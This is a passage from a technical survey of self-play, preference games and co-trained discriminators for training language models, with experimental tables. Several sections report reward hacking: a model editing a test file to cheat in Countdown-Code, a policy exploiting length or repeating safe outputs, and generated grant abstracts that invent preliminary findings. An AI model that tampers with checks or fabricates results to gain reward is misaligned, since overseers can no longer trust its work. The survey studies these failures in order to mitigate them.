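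They also bound the duality gap of the two-stage algorithm. After K rounds it is at most of order

(D + B)R²/√K,

where D is the largest KL divergence from the expert to any candidate policy and B reflects how widely the candidate rewards differ. The proof assumes a linear link, scores between −R and R, and candidates that include the true reward and the expert's policy. It covers the average of all the policies and rewards, whereas developers use the last model. Li and colleagues argue that SPIF's smaller R gives it a tighter bound than SPIN. Part of that advantage is a matter of units, because the payoffs shrink with R too. If we adapt the step sizes to R, the same proof gives a bound proportional to R, exactly like the payoffs.

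The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat examples and three rounds of self-play. The first three rows show averages over four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, and the last two show results on the GSM8K mathematics problems. SPACE is another successor to SPIN.

| Model and test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
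| Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.4 | 36.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.4 |

SPIF came first in every row, though its lead on the four benchmarks was about one point or less. On those benchmarks, SPIN barely differed from supervised fine-tuning, a much weaker result than Chen and colleagues reported. In a longer run, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. Both papers predict such a ceiling, since the target distribution never changes.

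### Preferences that form a cycle

A preference game starts with a function P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′, and has no expert. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No reward can explain these choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Such a cycle can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two thirds.

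Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to the first set of preferences still produces a reward. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B, because A wins most often overall. RL without a regulariser then always produces A, which loses to C 70% of the time. If the dataset contains no comparisons between A and B, a model fitted with the same loss ranks B first, although B loses to A 90% of the time.

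A policy can protect itself by mixing its answers. Against the policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), each of A, B and C wins exactly half the time, so no rival can do better than even. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′. Each answer's share is proportional to how one-sided the contest between the other two is, and C gets the most because A beats B so reliably. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, a 2025 paper on computing such equilibria, measures progress by the duality gap. For the policy that always produces A, the best rival is C, and the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

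*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) argues that the equilibrium also represents a divided population better than the reward-maximising policy does. In its example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a preference cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group switches the reward-maximising policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium keeps giving each answer about a third of the time.

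It is less clear how much cycles matter in real preference data. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model and a preference model from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the same data. On a public test, the preference model ranked 94.8% of reasoning pairs correctly and the reward model 87.8%, but the two were within two points on chat and safety. The preference model sees both answers at once, which may make them easier to compare, so its higher accuracy is not evidence of cycles.

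### Finding the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues first fit P to people's choices and then look for the equilibrium of

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π₀) + β KL(π′‖π₀),

which π maximises and π′ minimises. Both players pay for moving away from the anchor policy, and this makes the equilibrium unique. It satisfies

π⋆(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y ≻ π⋆)/β),

where P(y ≻ π⋆) is the chance that y beats an answer from π⋆. RLHF's best policy has the same form, with a fixed reward in place of this win rate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In the cyclic example with a uniform anchor and β = 0.1, it is (0.34, 0.22, 0.44).

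The game and RLHF can produce different policies even when a reward explains every choice. Suppose the anchor gives each of two answers half the time, and one answer's reward is 3 higher than the other's. At β = 1, RLHF gives the better answer 95% of the time and the game gives it only 61% of the time, because a win rate cannot exceed one no matter how large the difference in reward is. Ye and colleagues note that replacing P with its log-odds removes the discrepancy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so the game splits into two separate RLHF problems.

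One model is enough to find the equilibrium. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use the symmetry P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y). Because of this symmetry, two players who start with the same policy always receive the same updates, so a single policy can stand in for both. The policy generates several outputs, and each output's reward is its win rate against the others. The average of the policies over training then approaches the equilibrium, which Swamy and colleagues call the minimax winner.

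The experiments compared self-play with a method that kept retraining a reward model on new comparisons, using small choice problems and simulated robots. With cyclic preferences over three options, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, but the reward-model method usually settled on one option. When a true reward determined the preferences, self-play learned at least as quickly. Self-play sometimes did worse when the comparisons contained random errors, which a reward model can average out. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently hurt the reward-model method.

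In another test, a simulated ant walked on a plane, and each final position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. The ant's policy kept moving round the circle as training continued, so only its average over time resembled the equilibrium. The three-answer cycle shows why. A natural version of the update for language models is

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ exp(ηP(y ≻ πₜ)),

with step size η. Starting from the uniform policy, one step with η = 1 raises the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy from 0.0589 to 0.0604. Every later step raises it further, whatever the step size. Averaging helps, but keeping many copies of a large language model is expensive.

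Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent so that the last policy converges. The policy plays against a mixture proportional to πₜ¹⁻ʷ π₀ʷ, where w is the weight of the anchor. After T updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, this bound takes about 80,000 updates to fall below 0.01.

Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. With w = 0.125, it beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play (w = 0) won 49%, and a policy trained only against the starting model (w = 1) won 15%. The w = 1 policy beat the starting model in 94% of comparisons, while the self-play policy did so in 98%, even though the w = 1 policy was trained only to beat that model. The researchers caution that the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test,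 because the methods relied on different learned models and the settings were not tuned for each one.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the win-rate update into a simple regression called SPPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model estimates their win rates, and training minimises

E[(log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(P(y ≻ πₜ) − ½))²].

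SPPO makes an answer more likely if it wins more than half the time. Using 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, it raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 points for two models, to 28.5% for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and 38.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Models trained with iterated versions of DPO and a related method, IPO, tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimised against the same preference model, but those trained with SPPO did not.

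Later work has mostly concerned convergence. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that an "optimistic" version of the win-rate update, which anticipates the next round from the last two, brings the last policy to the original equilibrium without a KL penalty. After an initial phase, the duality gap shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability, which means that every answer, even gibberish, must win half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. This condition suits a game with a few good candidates better than the set of all texts. For games with the KL penalty, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that fast convergence of the last policy generally requires a further penalty for moving away from the previous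 policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the regularised game to diffusion models.

### One game or two?

| | GAN | SPIN | Preference game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second player | Discriminator | Evaluator built from the model's log-probabilities | Another policy |
| Fixed throughout | Real examples | Expert answers | Preference function |
| Equilibrium without an anchor penalty | Generator matches the examples | Model matches the expert | No rival wins more than half the time |

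We can write the preference game in the common form. Each rival π′ defines an evaluator r(y) = P(y ≻ π′), so choosing a rival means choosing from a restricted set of evaluators. Apart from its own KL penalty, the policy enters only through the average E_π[r], as the common objective requires. We can put the rival's KL penalty into ψ, along with a term that cancels E_p[r], which removes the target distribution from the objective.

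Li and colleagues make a more specific case for treating the two games as one. They count each of the model's answers as a positive example with weight P(y ≻ πₖ) and as a negative one with the remaining weight. With a linear link and a squared penalty, the best evaluator is proportional to P(y ≻ πₖ) − ½, and the resulting policy update is SPPO's. On this view, SPPO imitates a preference function the way SPIN imitates an expert. Without an anchor penalty, the evaluator also becomes constant at both equilibria, since every answer that the equilibrium policy uses wins exactly half the time.

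However, the equivalence holds only for individual updates. SPIN draws its positive examples from the same distribution p in every round, whereas the distribution of SPPO's positive examples changes with the policy. With β of at least one, an exact round of SPIN always brings the model closer to p, but an exact SPPO update in the cyclic example always takes the policy further from the equilibrium. Li and colleagues' duality-gap theorem assumes a fixed expert, so the shared form of the updates is not enough to extend it to SPPO.

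A mistaken evaluator also affects the games differently. SPIN builds a new evaluator in every round by comparing the model's latest answers with the expert's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard procedure for a preference game, in which developers fit P once and then compute the equilibrium. If P overrates flattery, both copies learn to flatter, and neither can expose the error because P judges both copies' answers. Swamy and colleagues consider the absence of adversarial training an advantage because it avoids the instability of GANs, but it also means that nothing in the game corrects P.

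Ye and colleagues reintroduce an adversarial evaluator. Given a fixed dataset of comparisons, their policy plays against both the strongest rival and the least favourable preference function that still fits the data. With n comparisons, its value falls short of the equilibrium value by order 1/√n, provided the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and its possible rivals. They doubt that real datasets do, because language models' answers differ so much. For example, the KL divergence between two Gemma models of different sizes averaged 456 nats.

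Ye and colleagues therefore also proposed collecting new comparisons during training. They ran three rounds, each time retraining the preference model on all the comparisons so far and then approximating the equilibrium by self-play. The final model won 17.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 9.4% for the best model trained on a fixed dataset and 4.6% for the starting model. The online method used both new labels and a game, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the game.

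## Language models trained against a learned opponent

In 2017, Lantao Yu and colleagues adapted GANs to text with SeqGAN. An image GAN passes gradients from the discriminator back through every pixel, but a text generator chooses one token at a time, and gradients cannot pass through that choice. The generator therefore has to learn by policy gradient, with the discriminator's output as its reward (Damani, Puri and colleagues, *Right in the Right Way*, 2026). *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial methods mostly fell out of favour once large language models arrived. In 2024, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues studied scalable forms of IRL as an alternative to fitting demonstrations by maximum likelihood (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*,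 2026). Since late 2025, several groups have trained large language models against a co-trained evaluator, which keeps updating on the generator's current outputs.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

Developers usually teach models to reason with RL on tasks that have a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Many other tasks have no verifier, only good example answers, which seldom record the reasoning behind them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) treat this reasoning as a hidden variable. Fitting the answers by maximum likelihood would then require summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to each answer. They avoid the sum by learning a reward for the answers alone, using maximum-entropy IRL with an anchor policy, as Li, Zeng and colleagues did for demonstrations.

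A single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question. The critic reads the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one more likely to be the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever its pick would be right less than 55% of the time. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the critic would do best to declare a tie every time, and every policy answer would get 0.6. Without ties, the critic would have to guess in this case, and the policy's rewards would be random.

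*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge that evaluates one answer at a time, without reasoning. The policy's reward is D, the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set. Because the judge is separate, it can be much larger than the policy. The table compares both methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers and with RL on a verifier's reward. All the models are from the Qwen family.

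| Task | Study | Generator size | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned evaluator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Cai and colleagues | 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | Cai and colleagues | 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication | Bou and colleagues | 0.6B | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code | Bou and colleagues | 1.7B | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | Bou and colleagues | 8B | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

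In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In Countdown-Code, it writes the expression into a program file, which a second file tests. (The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Countdown-Code, where they are average rewards out of 100 and a well-formed wrong answer earns 20.)

On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the strongest competing method without a verifier reached 49.3% by rewarding reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely. Cai and colleagues also ran three rounds of DPO, much like SPIN, with the expert's answer as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one. The best round reached 36.9%, below the untrained model's 44.2%. They trained on about 40,000 published poems for a task without a verifier. With GPT-5 as the judge, the seven-billion-parameter model's poems beat the originals in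 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

Bou and colleagues found that the size of the judge made a large difference. On Countdown-Code, a judge the same size as the generator led to an average reward of 71.8, while the result in the table required a judge with 32 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as the generator. They also trained for longer with the judge than with the verifier, so the comparison between the last two columns is not quite even. The judge may still have an advantage on hard problems. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, a verifier gives them all the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, but a judge can still score some higher than others.

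Tianzhu Ye and colleagues used a similar game for distillation in 2025. Training a student model on a teacher's token probabilities needs no discriminator, but companies that sell access to a model may provide only its answers. As Bou and colleagues describe the method, a discriminator trained alongside the student learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, so the student can train on its own answers without the teacher's probabilities.

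### What an ideal judge would reward

A judge that only guesses where an answer came from can replace a verifier if each question has one correct answer. Suppose the reference answer is always correct and the generator is correct with probability a. By the GAN formula, the best judge gives the correct answer a score of

D = 1/(1 + a)

and every wrong answer a score of zero. The reward is therefore the verifier's reward times a constant. The RL algorithm that Bou and colleagues use samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The constant cancels, so an ideal judge and a verifier would lead to the same policy update.

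This judge would classify a fraction 1 − a/2 of answers correctly, because it cannot tell a correct generated answer from a reference. At a = 0.95 its accuracy is 52.5%, close to chance, but its scores still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In the multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy likewise approached 50% while its scores remained higher for answers with smaller errors. A GAN's discriminator ends up giving the same score to all outputs that occur in the data, but it can still give low scores to outputs that never occur there.

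The formula does not guarantee that a real judge can recognise the product of two four-digit numbers without any working, so this needed an experiment. In Countdown, a problem often has several solutions, so a judge can penalise a correct one that GPT-5.5, which wrote the references, would rarely choose. In that experiment, the judge's accuracy stayed above chance.

On DeepMath, Cai and colleagues' critic has an easier task. The expert's answer in each pair is the dataset's final answer without the reasoning, so it can serve as an answer key. When they instead showed the critic one answer at a time, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to the 35.7% from supervised fine-tuning.

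*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) aims to learn a reward for individual reasoning steps from demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. To keep the classifier D from relying on the expert's style, the paper counts the policy's reasoning as a positive example if it ends in the same answer as the expert's. The negative examples are reasoning that ends in a different answer and expert reasoning with inserted errors. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in adversarial IRL, but the positive examples no longer come only from the target distribution, and the check for matching answers partly serves as a verifier.

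The experiments covered three models and three datasets of mathematical, medical and general questions. Accuracy was higher than after supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward for each. Scoring only the end of the reasoning usually worked best. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with a score only at the end, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score at every token, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Using the reward to choose among 16 sampled answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

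### Adding a discriminator to a task reward

A verifier may check only part of what people want. For example, a program can pass every test even though a model has needlessly rewritten it. Damani and colleagues therefore multiply the verifier's reward, which is 1 or 0, by D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, no matter how closely it resembles a demonstration.

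They chose D as the reward partly because it stays between 0 and 1. Leaving the verifier aside, they show that the average of the best discriminator's scores over the policy's outputs is

E_π[D] = ½ − ¼ Σₓ (p(x) − π(x))²/(p(x) + π(x)),

which rises as the two distributions get closer. The sum is the distance behind the least-squares GAN. However, a policy update holds D fixed, while the formula includes the change in D that follows. Differentiating the formula gives D² as the reward for reducing this distance. A reward of D instead follows the gradient of KL(p‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and π. Both distances are zero only when π = p, so the policy has the same target either way.

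In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with both a verifier and a discriminator to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 human corrections. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the verifier alone. Its edits stayed about as small as the human ones, whereas the model trained with only the verifier tended to rewrite programs from scratch. Training with only the discriminator kept edits small but did not improve accuracy.

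A second experiment used a version of Countdown-Code in which a model could cheat by changing the test file. With only the flawed test as its reward, a three-billion-parameter model cheated more than 96% of the time, at all three strengths of KL penalty that Damani and colleagues tried. They suggest that the penalty failed because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. With the discriminator, the cheating rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to about 60%, nearly as high as with a test the model could not alter. Cheating began to spread around step 30 but then fell back. We would expect this from a co-trained evaluator, because it learns to recognise a trick once the policy uses it often.

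The final rate of cheating is lower than exact matching predicts, since 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. If only 1% of the policy's passing answers cheated, an ideal discriminator would score cheating at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 and honest answers at about 0.48. Cheating would then earn a higher reward until it was as common in the policy's answers as in the demonstrations. Either the discriminator was not ideal or training ended too early, so the result does not show that the method removes bad behaviour present in its data.

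Damani and colleagues' discriminator alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy, whereas Bou and colleagues' judge did on a very similar task. Longer training is one likely reason. Damani and colleagues made one pass through 15,000 problems, while Bou and colleagues made about 17 passes through a set of the same size to reach their best result with the 32-billion-parameter judge. The judge's larger size probably helped too.

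### Keeping outputs varied

A policy can also exploit a reward by repeating outputs that score well. Wu and colleagues trained a small Transformer to accompany a live melody with chords, without access to the melody in advance. Its main reward came from fixed models that score how well chords fit a melody, and RL on this reward led the policy to repeat a few safe chords. They added a discriminator that distinguishes the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs, and used −log(1 − D) as an extra reward. In the table, harmony is the fraction of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

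| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| RL without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| RL with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Both RL versions had an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, so these were not enough to keep the chords varied. The gain in diversity was consistent across three training runs. Twelve musicians who played with the system rated it higher than an earlier RL system on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

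However, the discriminator could not replace the other rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalties for breaking musical and formatting rules, the policy produced invalid chord sequences, even though a discriminator should easily recognise these. This may be because they added the rewards together. The discriminator's reward, −log(1 − D), never falls below zero, so a high enough harmony score can make up for a low discriminator reward. Multiplying the rewards avoids this problem. On Countdown-Code, Damani and colleagues found that cheating was still rewarded when they added the rewards, but not when they multiplied them.

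For story writing, Damani and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 stories from Reddit. The task reward came from a fixed Gemini model, which judged whether each new story was better than the human one. In a separate evaluation by GPT-5.5, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% with the discriminator and slightly more without it. But the discriminator kept the mix of styles closer to that of the human stories. Without it, more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

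Bou and colleagues compared a co-trained judge with a frozen one. They asked an eight-billion-parameter model to write a research abstract on no specified subject, and used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given a real abstract beside each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward it gave rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With the co-trained judge, almost all the abstracts were biomedical and about as varied as at the start. The judges were different models with different kinds of reward, so we cannot attribute the contrast to freezing alone.

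In a larger experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles. Biomedical experts then tried to pick out the generated abstract from a pair. They were wrong 55% of the time for abstracts by the trained model, 44% for those by the same model before training and 37% for those by GPT-5.6 Sol. Five language models given the same task were wrong 35% of the time for abstracts by the trained model.

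Some of the later abstracts cited preliminary findings to support their hypotheses. The model had seen only a title, so it must have invented these findings. A judge that rewards resemblance to real proposals encourages such inventions, because real proposals often report preliminary results and the judge cannot check them.

### Evaluators built from named properties

A discriminator that reads whole answers can rely on any difference between them, including trivial ones. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator complete stories, it relied on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead led to steadier training and higher rewards.

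Wiliński and colleagues restrict the evaluator much further. Its input is only eight numbers for each answer: a score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both from a 27-billion-parameter model, five proportions that describe the topic, and the length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and pairwise products to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers, and the reward is log D. This is close to early apprenticeship learning, which used weighted sums of named features. People can read the classifier's 44 weights to see what raises the reward.

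The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF and 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for two audiences, adults and children. Each audience had its own classifier, but a single Qwen2.5-3B model served both audiences. The table gives this model's win rate against the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | From the original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
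| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| RL on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| RL on the learned reward | 72.1% | 85.8% |

When training started from the supervised fine-tuned model, the learned reward did best of the methods, though its 95% confidence interval overlaps with DPO's. When training started from the original model, it did no better than a plain average of two of its own features. With another model, Gemma 3 4B, the plain average was clearly better after supervised fine-tuning, at 75.9% against 61.8%. Much of the information about quality therefore comes from the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness, and learning how to combine its scores does not always help.

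Wiliński and colleagues also compared a frozen classifier with one refitted during training, starting both from the same initial fit. After supervised fine-tuning, the frozen classifier gave longer answers a higher reward, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the policy only 8% of the time, so the policy had far overshot its target by the classifier's measure. Refitting the classifier during training kept the average near 648 tokens.

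| Starting model | Features | Frozen evaluator | Co-trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | Seven, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Removing length from the evaluator's features left hardly any difference between freezing the evaluator and co-training it. Compared with the original model, removing length also raised the win rate much more than co-training did. Co-training is thus most useful when the evaluator has a feature the policy can easily exploit. Named features make such a problem easier to find and remove, but the evaluator cannot detect anything they leave out.

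The gains did not always come from matching the demonstrations, although the theory suggests they should. When training started from the original Qwen model, the distance between the two sets of feature values fell by 69%. The distance increased when training started from the fine-tuned model, which achieved the highest win rate with all eight features.

### Stability, controls and cost

| Study | How it steadies training | Main control | Added cost |
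|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Old answers in the critic's data, ties, one shared model | Supervised fine-tuning and a verifier | 15–32% more time per step than with a verifier |
| Bou and colleagues | Pauses in judge training when its accuracy is high | Verifier; a frozen judge for abstracts | Judge up to 19 times the generator's size |
| Fanconi and colleagues | 250 steps of critic training first | Supervised fine-tuning | A second network that scores tokens |
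| Damani and colleagues | Old answers in the discriminator's data, pauses above 80% accuracy | Task reward alone | A discriminator of the generator's size |
| Wu and colleagues | Pauses unless the policy scores well | Same rewards without the discriminator | A small Transformer |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Refitting on both initial and recent answers | Same evaluator, frozen | A small classifier and a large model to score features |

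In theory, the evaluator should stay close to its best response, but several of these studies limit its training. Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator only 67 times during 1,000 policy updates. After a warm-up, they updated it only when the average adversarial reward exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Without a slope limit like the Wasserstein critic's, a classifier that becomes too accurate may score all the policy's answers near zero, leaving RL little to distinguish them.

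The cycles that theory predicts appeared in experiments. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered. Cai and colleagues saw the rewards oscillate when they trained on poetry. In their mathematics experiments, the policy could return to old tricks that the critic no longer detected, so half of the critic's training pairs contained older answers from the policy. Without these, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Removing the critic's reasoning was almost as harmful, because the critic's verdict was then always a tie.

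Training the discriminator on old answers resembles averaging over past generators, which can stabilise a game but also moves the optimum. Suppose the target probabilities for answers A, B and C are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the current policy matches them, and the old answers came from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If half of the generated examples are old, the best discriminator gives A, B and C scores of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.25 instead of ½ each. These scores push the policy to produce A even more often and overshoot the target, which fits Pfau and Vinyals' earlier failure with old images. The language-model studies use old answers despite this bias so that the critic can still detect earlier tricks, and the bias should shrink as newer answers replace or outnumber the old ones.

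Developers can discard the critic after training, but it may still be useful. Cai and colleagues had their seven-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic could still rank the model's answers, whereas a GAN's discriminator at equilibrium gives every sample the same score.
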